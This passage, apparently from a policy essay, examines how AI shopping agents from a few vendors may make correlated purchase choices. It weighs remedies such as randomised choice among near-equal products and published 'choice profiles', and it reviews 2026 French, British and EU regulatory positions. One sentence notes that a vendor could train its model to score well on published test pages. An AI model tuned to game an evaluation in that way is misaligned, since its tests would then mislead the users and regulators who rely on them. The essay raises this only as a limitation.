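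Agents could choose at random among products that are nearly equal. If an agent treated two staplers as equal whenever it valued them within 50 cents of each other, its user would lose at most 50 cents. If a new stapler were one of eight near-equals, it would get about 125 of every 1,000 purchases and a chance to earn reviews. Ordinary software should make the random choice, since models are poor at choosing randomly.

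This rule would need protection against sellers who list one product several times. A seller that listed the same stapler under five names alongside seven rivals would get 5 of 12 draws, or 42% of purchases instead of 12.5%.

Spreading purchases over more vendors would help less if their models agree. In the plain version of the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, answers matched 58% of the time between copies and 36% between different models. If shopping followed the same pattern, two random purchases would match as follows:

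| Vendors with equal shares | Chance that two purchases match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 10 | 38% |

Adding vendors could never bring the figure below 36%. Mixing vendors also did little in the freight simulation, where showing carriers' remaining capacity worked better. More vendors would still limit the damage from one company's faulty update.

Advance notice of version changes would give sellers time to adjust, though it wouldn't make agents' choices any less alike. A manufacturer that expected to lose a fifth of its sales could order fewer parts. It would also need to test the new version before the switch, because it couldn't predict from the date alone whether sales would rise or fall.

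A published choice profile for each release could provide that information. It could report how often the model picks each product on a fixed set of pages, and how much weight it gives to price, ratings, badges and position. It would also need to include the prompts, the number of runs and the date so that results could be compared. ChoiceEval, the audit by Rienecker and colleagues, is a partial example because other researchers can rerun its questions, but it records recommendations instead of purchases.

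Profiles would help users compare vendors and help regulators spot a new bias. They would also show sellers what to optimize for, and a vendor could train its model to look good on the published test pages. Keeping some test pages secret would do more to limit this training by vendors than to limit optimization by sellers.

### What regulators have said

French and British authorities addressed shopping agents in 2026 but focused on the power of individual companies and the rights of individual users. France's Autorité de la concurrence reports in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May.

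That figure covers much more than shopping. In Forter's count of agent orders for late November, the same three companies had only 22% of orders, while Meta's Muse, which appeared after the opinion, had 53%. A regulator that watched only the three leaders from May would have missed most agent purchases six months later.

The Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, a press release on the opinion, warns that companies could use their agents to favour their own services, and that advertising and partnerships could influence answers. The authority also expects agents' share of traffic to shopping sites to grow from less than 5% to 20–25% by 2030. It asks for vigilance over the settings that influence how agents select, rank or recommend services. Choice profiles would be one way to keep watch, although the authority doesn't propose them. It prefers to enforce existing law first, and wants users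 to be able to move their data to another agent. Easier switching would make users less dependent on one vendor, but it wouldn't add variety if the new agent made the same choices.

When Muse launched in Britain on 24 November, the competition and consumer regulator, the CMA (2026), said that ordinary consumer law applies to personal AI agents. Suppliers must explain an agent's limits and risks, and let users easily control how much it does on its own. Meta changed its terms after talks with the regulator, which will keep reviewing how Muse works in practice. Suppliers' duties could help a user understand that asking for "a good stapler" leaves the choice of brand and price to the agent, but they don't address the combined effect of millions of such choices.

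European Union law may leave a similar gap. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) list fifteen objectives that can lead a platform away from independent advice, such as earning money from sales. They argue that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large digital platforms, limits some uses of the power to recommend through rules on ranking, data and transparency, but doesn't regulate the power itself. A default that emerged by accident in training might serve none of those objectives, yet it could still send most buyers to the same lamp. A regulator looking for a company that favours its own products would find nothing wrong.
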